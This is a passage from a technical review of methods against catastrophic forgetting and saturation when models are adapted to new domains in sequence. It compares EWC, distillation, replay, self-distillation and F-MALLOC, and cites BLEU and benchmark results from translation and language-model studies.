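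$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F_X\,\Delta$$

where $F_X$ is the full Fisher matrix computed on $X$. If $X$ is old-domain text, distillation therefore acts like EWC with the whole matrix instead of its diagonal, and nobody has to store the matrix. If $X$ is new-domain text, distillation protects whatever the new domain's predictions depend on, and those are the predictions that have to change.

In the two-weight example, the old domain depended only on the sum of the weights, and the new one used them separately. Distilling on old-domain text gives the penalty $\tfrac12(\theta_1+\theta_2)^2$, which is the old loss itself, so the model moves to (1, −1) without penalty. Distilling on new-domain text gives $\tfrac12(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$, which is the diagonal EWC penalty with λ = 1, so training again stops halfway.

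Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of unseen drift in *OPDArena*. They trained language models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights on mathematics and recorded how far the models' predictions moved on mathematical text and on seven unrelated tests. Drift on the unrelated tests tracked forgetting more consistently than drift on mathematics. In one run, a 1.5-billion-weight student learned to match a larger model on mathematics problems only, and its predictions moved 3.5 times as far on the unrelated tests as on mathematics. The teacher was a different model, not the student's earlier self, but here too the loss did not measure drift on other text.

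### Stored examples and unlabelled sentences

The most direct way to reduce forgetting is to keep some old examples. Resta and Bacciu (2024), in *Self-generated Replay Memories for Continual Neural Machine Translation*, trained a small translation model on four language pairs in turn, in both directions. After plain sequential training, the model scored 0.44 BLEU on French to English, which it had learned in the first stage. A model trained on all pairs together scored 40.60. When they mixed about 180,000 stored examples into later training, the model still scored 36.06 on French to English. It scored 24.27 on Italian to Romanian, from the last stage, about the same as with plain sequential training (24.14). This method requires storing a tenth of the original data, which contracts or privacy rules may forbid.

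Distillation needs only source sentences from the old domains, because the teacher can supply the targets. In *Continual Learning with Semi-supervised Contrastive Distillation for Incremental Neural Machine Translation*, Liang, Meng and colleagues (2024) took these sentences from each old domain's validation set. While the student trains on the new domain's sentence pairs, the frozen teacher processes the old German sentences, and an additional loss term for each earlier domain pulls the student's probabilities on those sentences towards the teacher's.

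The method also has a contrastive term. For each old sentence, this term pulls the student's internal representation towards the teacher's and pushes it away from that of a third model, which has to be trained separately on only the new domain.

The table gives BLEU scores on the old and new domains after two stages. For comparison, models fine-tuned on one domain alone scored 39.48 on IT and 24.04 on the Koran.

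| Training on the second domain | IT, then Koran: old / new | Koran, then IT: old / new |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 30.26 / 23.49 | 19.15 / 39.76 |
| Distillation on new-domain text | 36.69 / 23.57 | 19.40 / 39.40 |
| Distillation on old-domain text | 37.94 / 21.82 | 22.12 / 38.93 |
| The same, with the contrastive term | 39.87 / 22.03 | 23.15 / 39.28 |

In both orders, changing only the text raised the score on the old domain and lowered it on the new one. When IT came second, the model gained 2.7 points on the Koran and lost 0.5 on IT, which is a good exchange. When the Koran came second, the model gained 1.3 points on IT and lost 1.8 on the Koran, which may be only a move along the same trade-off curve. The contrastive term improved both domains in both orders.

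In the eight two-domain orders that include IT, the full method scored 3.2 to 7.0 points higher on the old domain than distillation on new-domain text. In six of them it scored lower on the new domain, by up to 1.9 points. For IT followed by law, the forgetting ratio fell from 22% to 4.5%, while the saturation ratio, measured against a model trained on both domains, rose from 1.1% to 4.3%. Old-domain text therefore greatly reduced forgetting but did not produce the drop in saturation that the simple argument predicts. One reason may be that distillation on new-domain text caused almost no saturation in these tests, leaving little to remove.

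Very little old-domain text is enough. Quality rose quickly with the first 50 unlabelled sentences for the Koran and the first 100 for IT, then levelled off. The source of the sentences matters, since arbitrary unlabelled text gave old-domain scores of 35.68 for IT and 21.23 for the Koran, both well below the full method.

### Text written by the old model

If no old sentences are available, the old model can generate some. Resta and Bacciu had their model generate sentences from only a marker for the desired language. They removed duplicates and sentences with two or more misspelled words, and had the same model translate the rest back into the other language. They stored the resulting pairs in a fixed-size buffer of about 360,000 examples and mixed them into the next stage's training data. The student trains on these pairs in the ordinary way, so it learns the words the teacher generated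 but not the teacher's full probabilities.

On the four language pairs above, the method kept 29.00 BLEU on French to English and reached 24.36 on Italian to Romanian. It lost 7 points more on the oldest pair than stored examples did, and it did not saturate. On a much larger collection of United Nations documents the results were as follows:

| Method | Arabic to English (first stage) | English to Spanish (last stage) |
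|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 6.74 | 49.93 |
| EWC | 53.84 | 8.49 |
| Self-generated examples | 29.07 | 49.95 |
| Stored examples | 39.84 | 47.04 |
| All pairs together | 52.41 | 45.01 |

EWC preserved the first language pair but blocked almost all learning of later ones. Resta and Bacciu tried strengths from 0.25 to 2,000, but a change of output language is especially hard for a penalty on weights to handle, because the new target text shares few tokens with the old. Successive domains in one language overlap far more, so both the forgetting and the saturation here are probably worse than they would be when adapting a model from IT to law.

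The method's main drawback is the time it takes to generate and translate up to 250,000 sentences after each stage. Increasing the number of generated sentences from 100,000 to 250,000 raised average BLEU from 22.67 to 23.66. The generated sentences were shorter than real ones, and in most of the smaller collection they were also less varied.

### The current model's own answers

Another problem with distillation on reference translations is that the student learns to predict the next token after correct human-written text, but in use it continues its own text. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by training on answers the student writes itself. The teacher computes next-token probabilities at every position of an answer, and training pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

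If the teacher is the earlier model without further help, it has not learned the new domain and can only restrain the student's learning. Recent methods therefore put the correct answer into the teacher's prompt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such method, self-distillation fine-tuning. A 7-billion-weight model solved 42% of a set of tool-use problems unaided and all of them when its prompt contained a worked answer. Adding the answer to the prompt also changed the model's predictions less than fine-tuning did (a divergence from the original model of 0.68, against 1.26). Such a teacher gives correct answers in the new domain, phrased as the student would phrase them.

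Models trained with their method on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning learned more than with ordinary fine-tuning and lost little general ability. When one model learned all three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones, while with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined once training on the next began. In a test on news events, the model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, against 80% with ordinary fine-tuning, but the results for that test don't cover what the model lost.

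The method takes about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to use the example in its prompt. On science questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but 4 points better with a 7-billion-weight model and 7 points better with a 14-billion-weight model. Shenfeld and colleagues also had difficulty teaching a model to write out its reasoning if it did not already do so. This is another case of saturation, because the method keeps the model close to its existing habits even when the new task requires different ones.

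Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used self-distillation to teach tool use to Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights. Its average on five general tests stayed at 66.0, but its tool-use accuracy fell from 52.6% to 35.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised tool-use accuracy to 66.0% and lowered the general average to 64.0.

Their own variant runs both models on the fixed correct answer, which is also included in the teacher's prompt, so neither model has to generate any text. It reached 67.0% on tool use with a general average of 64.8. On a 3-billion-weight model, it scored 66.3% on tool use against 60.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, but both had a general average of 59.7, so the variant seems to help mostly with learning the new task.

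*RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds on-policy distillation to the ordinary loss. The original model rewrites each reference answer in its own words. A filter discards rewrites whose meaning has drifted, and another model merges the rest with the references. The student trains on the merged answers. For the distillation term, the student also writes its own answers, and the original model, with the merged answer in its prompt, supplies the probabilities.

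A running ratio of the two losses sets the distillation coefficient, so that both terms stay about equal in size. As the student approaches the teacher and the distillation loss shrinks, the coefficient grows. Li and colleagues adapted three small models separately to each of five domains, including business, law and science. The table gives average accuracy on the domain, then on general questions, in per cent:

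| Method | SmolLM3 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.6 / 68.0 | 7.3 / 46.0 | 11.6 / 52.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.8 / 61.5 | 15.1 / 36.8 | 17.1 / 31.5 |
| On-policy distillation, no answer in the teacher's prompt | 12.7 / 60.7 | 13.6 / 40.4 | 17.4 / 40.2 |
| RAFT | 17.2 / 66.8 | 16.5 / 40.1 | 21.6 / 43.2 |

RAFT beat ordinary fine-tuning on both measures for all three models, and scored 0.5 to 6.5 points higher on a test of following instructions. But all the domain accuracies are low and the test sets are small. Li and colleagues compared fixed and automatic coefficients on the culture domain, where scores move in steps of about 1.6 points, which implies about 60 questions. A coefficient of 0.1 gave 16.7% on the domain and 57.5% on general questions, a coefficient of 1 gave 15.0% and 64.5%, and the automatic coefficient gave 19.7% and 65.0%. On the domain,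 the automatic coefficient beat the better fixed one by only about two questions.

None of these adaptations went through several domains in turn. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested training on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in sequence. It compared reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, with a closely related form of self-distillation in which the teacher's prompt contains feedback. Self-distillation learned faster at first, reaching 56.4% on mathematics against 44.7% for reinforcement learning. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, barely above the original model's 32.7%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from the original 48.9%. When 5% of the student's weights were blended into the teacher's at every step, the model collapsed after the third domain. Reinforcement learning ended above the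 original model in every category, but it needs answers that a program can check, and translations and legal summaries can't be checked that way.

Training on the student's own texts does not by itself prevent forgetting. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model on its own answers to mathematics problems, scored by different teachers. With a teacher trained by reinforcement learning, the model's mathematics score rose by 14.2 points and its score on unrelated tests by 0.8. With a teacher trained by ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems, the mathematics score rose by 13.0 points, but the score on the other tests fell by 4.1. When the teacher was the original model with the solution in its prompt, the score on the other tests barely changed (−0.05), but the mathematics score fell by 3.0.

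Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, offer a theory of when the method should work. They treat reasoning as a path through a graph and prove that learning from a teacher with hints about the key steps changes only the weights for those steps. Training on complete solutions changes the weights for every step, including routine ones that other tasks share. The proof assumes that the original model already handles the routine steps and that related tasks agree on the key ones. Two domains that need different translations of "Anlage" would violate the second assumption.

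### Targets the original model finds likely

Another approach changes the training text so that less of it is unfamiliar to the model. In *MixSD* (2026), the original model writes the targets token by token. For each token, it receives one of two prompts at random, either with or without the new fact, followed by the text written so far. The mixing rate is the share of tokens generated from the prompt without the fact. The student then trains on the finished text with the ordinary loss.

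In the experiments, models learned invented facts about fictional people and places and then took five general tests in mathematics, programming and knowledge. The table gives recall of the new facts, then the average on the general tests, in per cent:

| Method | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 / 56.5 | 0 / 82.6 | 0 / 72.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99 / 14.3 | 100 / 43.2 | 100 / 46.1 |
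| On-policy self-distillation | 99 / 5.1 | 100 / 60.6 | 99 / 61.8 |
| Mixing rate 0 | 96 / 8.6 | 99 / 76.4 | 100 / 66.7 |
| Mixing rate 0.3 | 100 / 39.9 | 94 / 74.3 | 99 / 70.0 |
| Mixing rate 0.5 | 97 / 40.3 | 89 / 77.5 | 97 / 72.4 |
| Mixing rate 0.7 | 71 / 36.1 | 85 / 79.9 | 73 / 70.8 |

With a mixing rate of 0, the model restates the fact in its own words. This alone prevents much of the damage in the two larger models. The smallest model benefits only when the targets also contain tokens written without the fact.

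The mixing rate acts on the average target like a distillation weight, so above 0.5 the model's old prediction can again outweigh the new fact. In the smallest and largest models, recall stays high up to a rate of 0.5 and drops sharply at 0.7. On a second task, invented arithmetic operations with worked steps, saturation began at a lower mixing rate. The 8-billion-weight model scored 89.1% at a rate of 0.3 and 52.0% at 0.5, probably because one wrong token in a worked step can make the rest of the calculation wrong.

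According to *MixSD*, unlikely targets push the weights in harmful directions. The original model gave a probability below 0.03% to between 27% and 42% of the tokens in the ordinary targets, compared with 4% to 8% of those in targets mixed at a rate of 0.3. Forgetting correlated only weakly with the total distance the weights moved (0.02 to 0.34 across the three sizes) and more strongly with their movement in directions with high Fisher information (0.56 to 0.82). EWC penalizes movement in those directions, whereas *MixSD* changes the targets so that training pushes the weights less in those directions.

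The program generates the targets once before training, which takes much less compute than generating new answers at every step. The experiments use models with up to 8 billion weights and add knowledge in one stage, so they do not show whether the protection accumulates over several domains.

### Whether this is replay under another name

The distillation method of Liang and colleagues can largely be seen as replay, with the name regularisation obscuring its need for old data. It uses no old training pairs, but it does use sentences from each old domain. Their main comparisons do not include ordinary replay of the same sentences with their human translations, so it is hard to say how much the teacher's probabilities add.

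The label matters less than which data a team must keep. If a customer's contract requires the team to delete every document, the team can't keep even 100 source sentences. If the contract covers only that customer's files, the team can collect public text of the same kind, and the method still works without translations. Self-generated replay needs only the old model, but that model can reproduce its training text. Resta and Bacciu found that 4% to 7% of the sentences generated after training on United Nations documents were copies of training sentences, mostly country names and section titles. In the smaller collection, the share was below 0.5%. A deletion rule that covers the generated sentences would have to cover the model too, because the model can generate the copies again.

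RAFT, *MixSD* and the method of Shenfeld and colleagues are not replay in this sense, because their prompts come only from the new domain and the team keeps nothing but the model. They therefore never compare the two models on old-domain text. They rely on the new training text being close enough to the model's own writing that its other abilities survive. The four-domain results of Wang and colleagues are a reason to check whether those abilities survive, even with a small old-domain test set.

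## What five-domain translation experiments found

Studies of forgetting and saturation in translation models on real text have produced conflicting results. Thompson and colleagues adapted models once and found that EWC could preserve much of the general-domain quality without reducing quality in the new domain. Wu and colleagues adapted a model to five domains in turn, without reusing any earlier training text, and found that models trained with EWC or distillation forgot a lot, learned the newest domain badly, or both. Cao and colleagues used the same five domains and found almost no loss of quality in the new ones.

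### One step, from general text to patents

Thompson and colleagues adapted models to patent abstracts in six directions, translating from English into German, Russian and Chinese and from each of those into English. The models were small recurrent networks, an older design than the Transformer. For each direction, they ran EWC with three learning rates and four strengths (12 runs), and distillation with three learning rates and five weights from 0.1 to 0.9 (15 runs). They plotted each run by its scores on patents and on general text, and took the outer boundary of each method's points as its trade-off curve. The boundary includes straight lines between runs, which no single model reaches, so the curves make both methods look slightly better than they are.

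EWC's curve was better than distillation's at every point in five of the six directions. From Russian to English, distillation reached a slightly higher score on patents, but with a lower score on general text. The learning rate also had a large effect, so tuning only the penalty at one learning rate can miss much of a method's curve.

The table shows BLEU on general text. For distillation and EWC, it gives the best run among those that did at least as well on patents as plain fine-tuning:

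| Direction | Before adaptation | Plain fine-tuning | Distillation | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 24.2 | 5.7 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| German to English | 29.6 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 26.6 |
| English to Russian | 23.3 | 8.1 | 11.8 | 16.8 |
| Russian to English | 28.6 | 10.4 | 21.2 | 21.5 |
| English to Chinese | 39.5 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 24.1 |
| Chinese to English | 43.5 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 28.7 |

On general text, EWC scored 8.6 to 18.8 points higher than plain fine-tuning, recovering 54% to 85% of what plain fine-tuning lost. But the models still lost 10% to 39% of their original score, and retaining more of it made patent translations worse. In the two Chinese directions, distillation scored the same as plain fine-tuning, presumably because every distillation weight Thompson and colleagues tried made patent translations somewhat worse. They used label smoothing with EWC but not with distillation,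 which may explain a little of the gap between the two methods.

Saunders, Stahlberg and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptive Inference for Neural Machine Translation*, added a second step. They adapted an English–German news model first to TED talks and then to a very small IT corpus of 11,000 sentence pairs. They tuned the penalty strength on validation text from both the old and the new domains. The scores after both steps were:

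| Training | News | TED talks | IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| News model, not adapted | 37.8 | 25.3 | 35.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 8.0 | 6.9 | 56.3 |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 32.3 | 22.6 | 56.9 |
| EWC | 35.8 | 24.6 | 57.0 |

EWC forgot little and did not saturate. It learned IT slightly better than plain fine-tuning, perhaps because its penalty limits overfitting on such a small corpus. Its score on TED talks fell from 27.0 just after learning them to 24.6 at the end. That is a loss of only 9%, but it is larger than the whole benefit of adapting to TED talks, since the original news model already scored 25.3.

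Carrión and Casacuberta (2025), in *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Machine Translation*, tested a related penalty on low-rank updates. Low-rank updating freezes the model's weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to each weight matrix, so far fewer numbers can change. They moved an English–Spanish model from health to legal text. With the penalty weighted by importance, the model kept the most of its performance on health text but learned legal text worst. Training without a penalty did the reverse, and an equal penalty on all parameters came in between. Their importance formula averages the gradients without squaring them. Unsquared gradients largely cancel once training has converged, so the result may not carry over to EWC.

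### Five domains in turn, without old text

Wu and colleagues started from a much stronger model, the German–English system that won the news task of the 2019 WMT translation competition. They trained it in turn on IT, the Koran, law, medicine and film subtitles. The corpora range from 17,000 sentence pairs for the Koran to 500,000 for subtitles. They ran the experiment with five random domain orders and averaged the results. No method could reuse text from earlier domains.

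For EWC they accumulated the Fisher information over domains, as Huszár proposed. They gave ordinary distillation its small fixed weight of about 0.09, and also tested dynamic distillation, in which the weight grows with each domain, without the bias correction that Cao and colleagues had paired with it. The table shows BLEU at the end of the sequence. The published average covers all six domains, including general news text, so the table also gives the mean for the five added domains alone:

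| Method | General text | Five added domains | All six | FR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model per domain | 38.00 | 43.36 | 42.47 | – |
| Mixed training on all five | 21.24 | 43.07 | 39.43 | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 15.81 | 22.52 | 21.40 | 47.80% |
| EWC | 24.57 | 33.92 | 32.36 | 11.47% |
| Distillation | 22.80 | 29.53 | 28.41 | 32.79% |
| Dynamic distillation | 27.88 | 29.91 | 29.57 | 15.33% |
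| F-MALLOC | 39.54 | 40.78 | 40.57 | 0.71% |

EWC did best of the three penalties, but its mean on the added domains was 9 points below that of mixed training. The two forms of distillation had almost the same mean. With the small fixed weight, the model lost a third of its score on earlier domains. The growing weight halved this forgetting, but the model learned the domains less well in the first place.

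The mixed-domain model is a poor upper bound for the six-domain average because Wu and colleagues trained it on a mix of the five added domains without any general text. It lost 44% of its general-domain score, so their own method, F-MALLOC, could beat it overall despite scoring 2.3 points lower on the added domains.

They also ran each penalty at a single setting and did not report the strength of the EWC penalty. Thompson and colleagues found that this setting greatly affects the result, so the table is better evidence that these methods can go wrong over five domains than that EWC is better than distillation.

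### F-MALLOC: reserving units for each domain

F-MALLOC avoids the penalty by giving each domain its own part of the network. The feed-forward part of each Transformer layer in this model has 8,192 hidden units. Each unit compares the input with one set of weights and, if it activates, adds a second set of weights to the output. Wu and colleagues treat each unit as a memory cell that they can reserve for a domain, and they freeze everything else in the model.

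The procedure has three steps:

1. Find the units that the general domain needs least. The program runs general sentences through the model with and without dropout, which switches off random units, and compares the two sets of predictions. It then computes how strongly the difference depends on each unit. The 20% of units with the least influence become free.
2. Train on the new domain and, at the same time, learn a switch between 0 and 1 for each unit. Training gradually pushes the switches towards 0 or 1. They start from the general domain's units, so the new domain can build on what those units already do.
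3. Lock the units that the new domain uses. Later domains can still use a locked unit, but training no longer changes its weights.

The model barely forgets a domain because the units the domain relies on hardly change. The remaining loss comes from switches that are not quite 0 or 1. When Wu and colleagues let the switches stay softer, FR rose from 0.24% to 10.81% on one domain order. Choosing how many units to free still involves a mild trade-off. On the same order, freeing 5% of the units gave an average BLEU of 39.09, freeing 20% gave 40.55, and freeing 40% gave 39.88 with more forgetting. Wu and colleagues count about 40% of the memory as still free after five domains, presumably meaning 40% of the 20% of units that were freed, since the general domain keeps the rest.

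F-MALLOC shows some saturation. On IT, law and medicine, its final scores were 6% to 9% below those of models fine-tuned on each domain alone. Since it forgets almost nothing, the model must have learned these domains less well, probably because only a small part of the network was free to change.

It also needs a domain label for each sentence to apply the right switches, while EWC and distillation produce one model that translates any sentence without a label. This makes no difference to a team whose customers submit text through separate accounts, but it matters a lot for a public translation service, where the near-zero FR overstates the advantage.

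### Saturation on the last domain

Wu and colleagues show the saturation ratio only as curves over the five stages. On these, EWC and dynamic distillation have high saturation, and ordinary distillation is close to plain fine-tuning. Exact values can be calculated for the last domain of a sequence, because its final score is also its score just after the model learned it. They publish all scores for the order IT, Koran, law, medicine, subtitles. The table compares the subtitles scores with two possible references, the mixed-domain model (29.87) and a model fine-tuned on subtitles alone (32.01):

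| Method | BLEU on subtitles | SR, mixed reference | Shortfall, subtitles-only reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 30.65 | −2.6% | 4.2% |
| EWC | 26.16 | 12.4% | 18.3% |
| Distillation | 31.61 | −5.8% | 1.2% |
| Dynamic distillation | 24.62 | 17.6% | 23.1% |
| F-MALLOC | 31.93 | −6.9% | 0.2% |

Distillation's SR was negative because the mixed model was a weak reference for subtitles. The subtitles-only model scored higher than both, so distillation fell short of the best score achieved on this domain.

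A likely reason is that mixed training favoured law at the expense of subtitles. Law makes up 52% of the tokens in the mixed data. Subtitles make up about a third of the sentence pairs but only 17% of the tokens, because the lines are short. The mixed model scored 60.35 on law, 3.2 points better than the law-only model, so it would have been the stricter reference if law had come last. The SR of a sequence therefore depends on which domain comes last as well as on the method.

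Plain fine-tuning, without a penalty, scored 4.2% lower than the subtitles-only model, probably because it started from a model already trained on four other domains. The penalties lowered the score by a further 4.5 points with EWC and 6.0 points with dynamic distillation.

### The general domain that FR omits

FR leaves out the general text, where the losses were large. In the same order of domains, EWC's score on general text fell from 38.00 to 22.86, a loss of 40%, while its published FR was only 10.10%. Counting general text as one more earlier domain changes the comparison:

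| Method | Published FR | Loss on general text | FR including general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 37.4% | 44.7% | 38.9% |
| EWC | 10.1% | 39.8% | 16.0% |
| Distillation | 27.1% | 31.8% | 28.1% |
| Dynamic distillation | 12.2% | 20.1% | 13.8% |

EWC now forgets more than dynamic distillation in this order. Over all five orders, EWC's lead shrinks from 3.9 percentage points to 1.3. These figures may understate the problem for a team that mostly translates general text, because general text and the Koran count equally in them.

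EWC protected the domains very unevenly. IT, which the model learned first, still scored 45.81 after four more domains, close to the mixed model's 46.17, while the score on general text had fallen by two fifths. The penalty was probably weak during IT training, when it depended only on the Fisher information of the general text, and became much stronger once IT's Fisher information was added. This would be the problem of mis-scaled Fisher values described earlier. The published scores do not show when the general-text score fell, so this explanation is only a guess, but it fits Cao and colleagues' observation that general-domain quality seemed to fall most at the first adaptation.

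### The order of the domains

The averages over five orders hide large differences between them. For EWC the results were:

| Order | Mean BLEU | FR |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitles, law, Koran, medicine, IT | 35.21 | 5.15% |
| IT, Koran, law, medicine, subtitles | 32.72 | 10.10% |
| Koran, medicine, IT, law, subtitles | 32.78 | 12.11% |
| Medicine, law, Koran, subtitles, IT | 31.16 | 13.59% |
| Law, IT, medicine, subtitles, Koran | 29.94 | 16.40% |

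With EWC, the model forgot three times as much in the worst domain order as in the best. The orders in the first and fourth rows differ only in that subtitles and medicine change places, and that swap raised FR from 5.15% to 13.59% and lowered the mean BLEU by 4 points. EWC's mean BLEU varied by 5.3 points across orders, more than the 2.8-point gap between the averages of EWC and dynamic distillation, so a test on a single order could easily rank two methods wrongly.

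Some methods are less sensitive to domain order. F-MALLOC's mean BLEU varied only from 40.39 to 40.76. The standard deviation of dynamic distillation's IT score over the five orders was 1.8 points, against 5.6 for EWC and 17.6 for plain fine-tuning, which does very well on IT when IT comes last and very badly otherwise. Dynamic distillation's stability is not much of an advantage, though, because its scores were consistently low.

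In *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, Li and Hiratani (2025) derived the final error of a linear network that learns tasks in sequence without any penalty. They found two rules for the best order. The tasks least like the others should come first and the most typical task last, and neighbouring tasks should be dissimilar. Both rules also held for neural networks that classified images.

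Wu and colleagues' results partly fit the first rule. Earlier work on the same corpora, which they cite, found that IT was the domain most entangled with the others and the Koran was the most isolated. As the rule predicts, the best order for EWC ends with IT and the worst ends with the Koran. But the order with the second-highest forgetting also ends with IT, and the order that begins with the Koran is only average. None of the five orders starts with the Koran and ends with IT, which would be the best test.

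Researchers disagree about the second rule. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) found that moving between dissimilar tasks often helped linear models, but always choosing the most dissimilar remaining task could increase forgetting when the model saw each task only once. By contrast, *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) found less forgetting when two similar tasks were close together in a sequence of six. *Can Similarity-Based Domain-Ordering Reduce Catastrophic Forgetting for Intent Recognition?* (2024) also found less forgetting with similar domains side by side, but only in the smaller of two language models. The order made no significant difference to the larger one.

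Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. Li and Hiratani minimised the final error on all tasks, which combines learning and forgetting. Yıldız, Punia and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models*, measured the two separately. They trained four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, on 159 domains from Wikipedia and academic papers, with similar domains next to each other or in random order. The table gives the average perplexity for the smallest and largest models, where lower is better:

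| Model and order | Each domain just after training on it | All domains at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million weights, similar | 19.46 | 27.52 |
| 117 million weights, random | 21.04 | 22.47 |
| 1.5 billion weights, similar | 12.28 | 15.29 |
| 1.5 billion weights, random | 13.89 | 15.24 |

When similar domains followed one another, all four models learned each new domain better, since the previous one had prepared them for it. When the order was random, they remembered more at the end, although the difference nearly disappeared in the largest model. Changing the order therefore traded learning against forgetting in the smaller models, much as changing the penalty strength does. Most teams adapt the model to each domain as customers or data arrive, so they cannot choose the order. For them, order is mainly a risk, because a method that did well in one order may do much worse in theirs.

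### Why Cao and colleagues found almost no saturation

Cao and colleagues added the domains in the order that starts with IT, one of the five orders Wu and colleagues later used. EWC and distillation lowered BLEU by at most 0.62 on any new domain. On general text, their full method scored 3 to 4 points higher than plain fine-tuning. They published scores only for general text and the newest domain, so their experiment does not show how well the model still translated IT text after training on law.

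The results of the two teams on subtitles, the last domain, are very different:

| Method | Cao and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 30.02 | 30.65 |
| Distillation, fixed weight | 29.91 (w = 0.7) | 31.61 (w ≈ 0.09) |
| EWC | 29.51 | 26.16 |
| Dynamic distillation, no bias correction | 29.73 | 24.62 |

Plain fine-tuning scored about the same in both experiments. EWC lowered the score by 0.5 points in one and 4.5 in the other, and dynamic distillation lowered it by 0.3 and 6.0. The setups differ in at least four ways that might explain why the drops were so different.

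Bias correction is the easiest to rule out. Cao and colleagues ran their method with and without it (see the table), and it lowered the score on any new domain by at most 0.29 points. Their EWC and fixed-weight distillation runs never used it. Bias correction did reduce forgetting, since removing it lowered the general-domain score by 0.9 to 2.1 points, a large part of their total gain of 3 to 4.

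Different penalty strengths could explain the EWC results, but neither team reports the strength it used. A weak penalty would interfere little with learning new domains but would also prevent little forgetting, and Cao and colleagues did find EWC less effective than distillation when they split a single domain into stages. Saunders and colleagues' experiments also suggest that strength matters, since EWC with a carefully tuned strength caused no saturation over two domains. This explanation fails for dynamic distillation, whose weight follows a formula. If Wu and colleagues used the same formula with the same settings, the distillation weight on subtitles was about 0.8 in both experiments.

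The base model may matter more. Cao and colleagues trained their own Transformer, which was half as wide as the competition-winning model that Wu and colleagues used. With dynamic distillation, on the fifth added domain, the new domain's word ends up more probable than the teacher's preferred word only if the teacher favors its own word by less than about 0.2 in probability. A weaker teacher usually spreads its probabilities more evenly, so it blocks the new word less often. But a stronger teacher is also right more often, and neither team measured how confident its teachers were.

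Gu, Hu and Feng (2022), in *Continual Learning of Neural Machine Translation within Low Forgetting Risk Regions*, provide some evidence for the effect of a strong base model. They adapted a large model that translates between 50 languages to the same five domains in a single step, without replay. The table gives average BLEU on the original languages and on the new domains:

| Training | Original languages | New domains |
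|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | 23.66 | 31.64 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 10.46 | 42.26 |
| Distillation (w = 0.5) | 21.70 | 37.25 |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 21.94 | 38.34 |
| EWC | 22.24 | 38.15 |

EWC kept 94% of the model's score on its original languages but gained only 61% as much as plain fine-tuning on the new domains. So saturation can be severe after a single step. This doesn't isolate the effect of the base model, because Gu and colleagues also chose their own penalty strengths. When they varied EWC's strength from 0.001 to 5, the model kept more of its old ability and learned less of the new domains under stronger penalties.

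The fourth difference is that Cao and colleagues used a memory of up to 50,000 old examples. Wu and colleagues blame the poor results of distillation on the lack of such a memory. This explanation is convincing for forgetting but less so for saturation, because stored examples do not change the distillation target on the new domain's text. They could help indirectly by keeping the teacher from losing general knowledge that is also useful for subtitles.

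Gu and colleagues found that a penalty can lower scores on both new and old material when mixed-in old text is already preventing forgetting. In a separate experiment, they taught their model Greek and Slovak while mixing in text from three languages it already knew. EWC scored 21.02 on the new languages, against 28.51 for plain fine-tuning, and 26.32 against 32.30 on the old ones. New languages are a harder test than new domains, however.

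The most likely explanation is that Cao and colleagues used a weak EWC penalty, and that their dynamic distillation benefited from a less confident teacher, the memory, or both. Running dynamic distillation with and without the memory, starting from both the smaller base model and the competition winner, would test the explanation for distillation.

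## What has been measured in large language models

Adapting a large language model puts more abilities at risk than adapting a translation model, because a large language model can also do arithmetic, write code and answer questions in several languages. The team adapting it also rarely has the text it learned these abilities from. In *An Empirical Investigation Towards Efficient Multi-Domain Language Model Pre-training*, Arumae, Sun and Bhatia (2020) moved RoBERTa, a much smaller forerunner of today's models, from general to biomedical and then clinical text. They found that EWC strengths above 1 nearly stopped the forgetting but left the model poor at biomedical tasks.

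### EWC on every weight of Gemma 2

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, applied EWC to all the weights of the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They trained it further on a tenth of a large collection of Lithuanian web text while trying to keep its abilities in English. They did not have Google's pre-training text, so they computed the Fisher information on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

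Each model was trained with one of six penalty strengths, from 0 to $10^{12}$, and tested on seven benchmarks in English and Lithuanian. Without a penalty, accuracy dropped sharply. The model could no longer solve school mathematics problems, probably because the Lithuanian web text contained so little mathematics. With a moderate penalty, the model kept its English accuracy on all seven benchmarks, and its Lithuanian accuracy rose on five. At $10^{12}$ the model hardly differed from the original, which is complete saturation.

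Over most of this range the penalty helped with both languages, so there was almost no trade-off. This is probably because training without the penalty damaged the model in general, lowering its accuracy in Lithuanian too. The learning rate of 0.0002 is high for training every weight. Fluency was more sensitive to λ than accuracy was. As λ rose above about $10^9$, a second model, built for Lithuanian, scored the answers as less natural, while the benchmark scores held up to higher values of λ.

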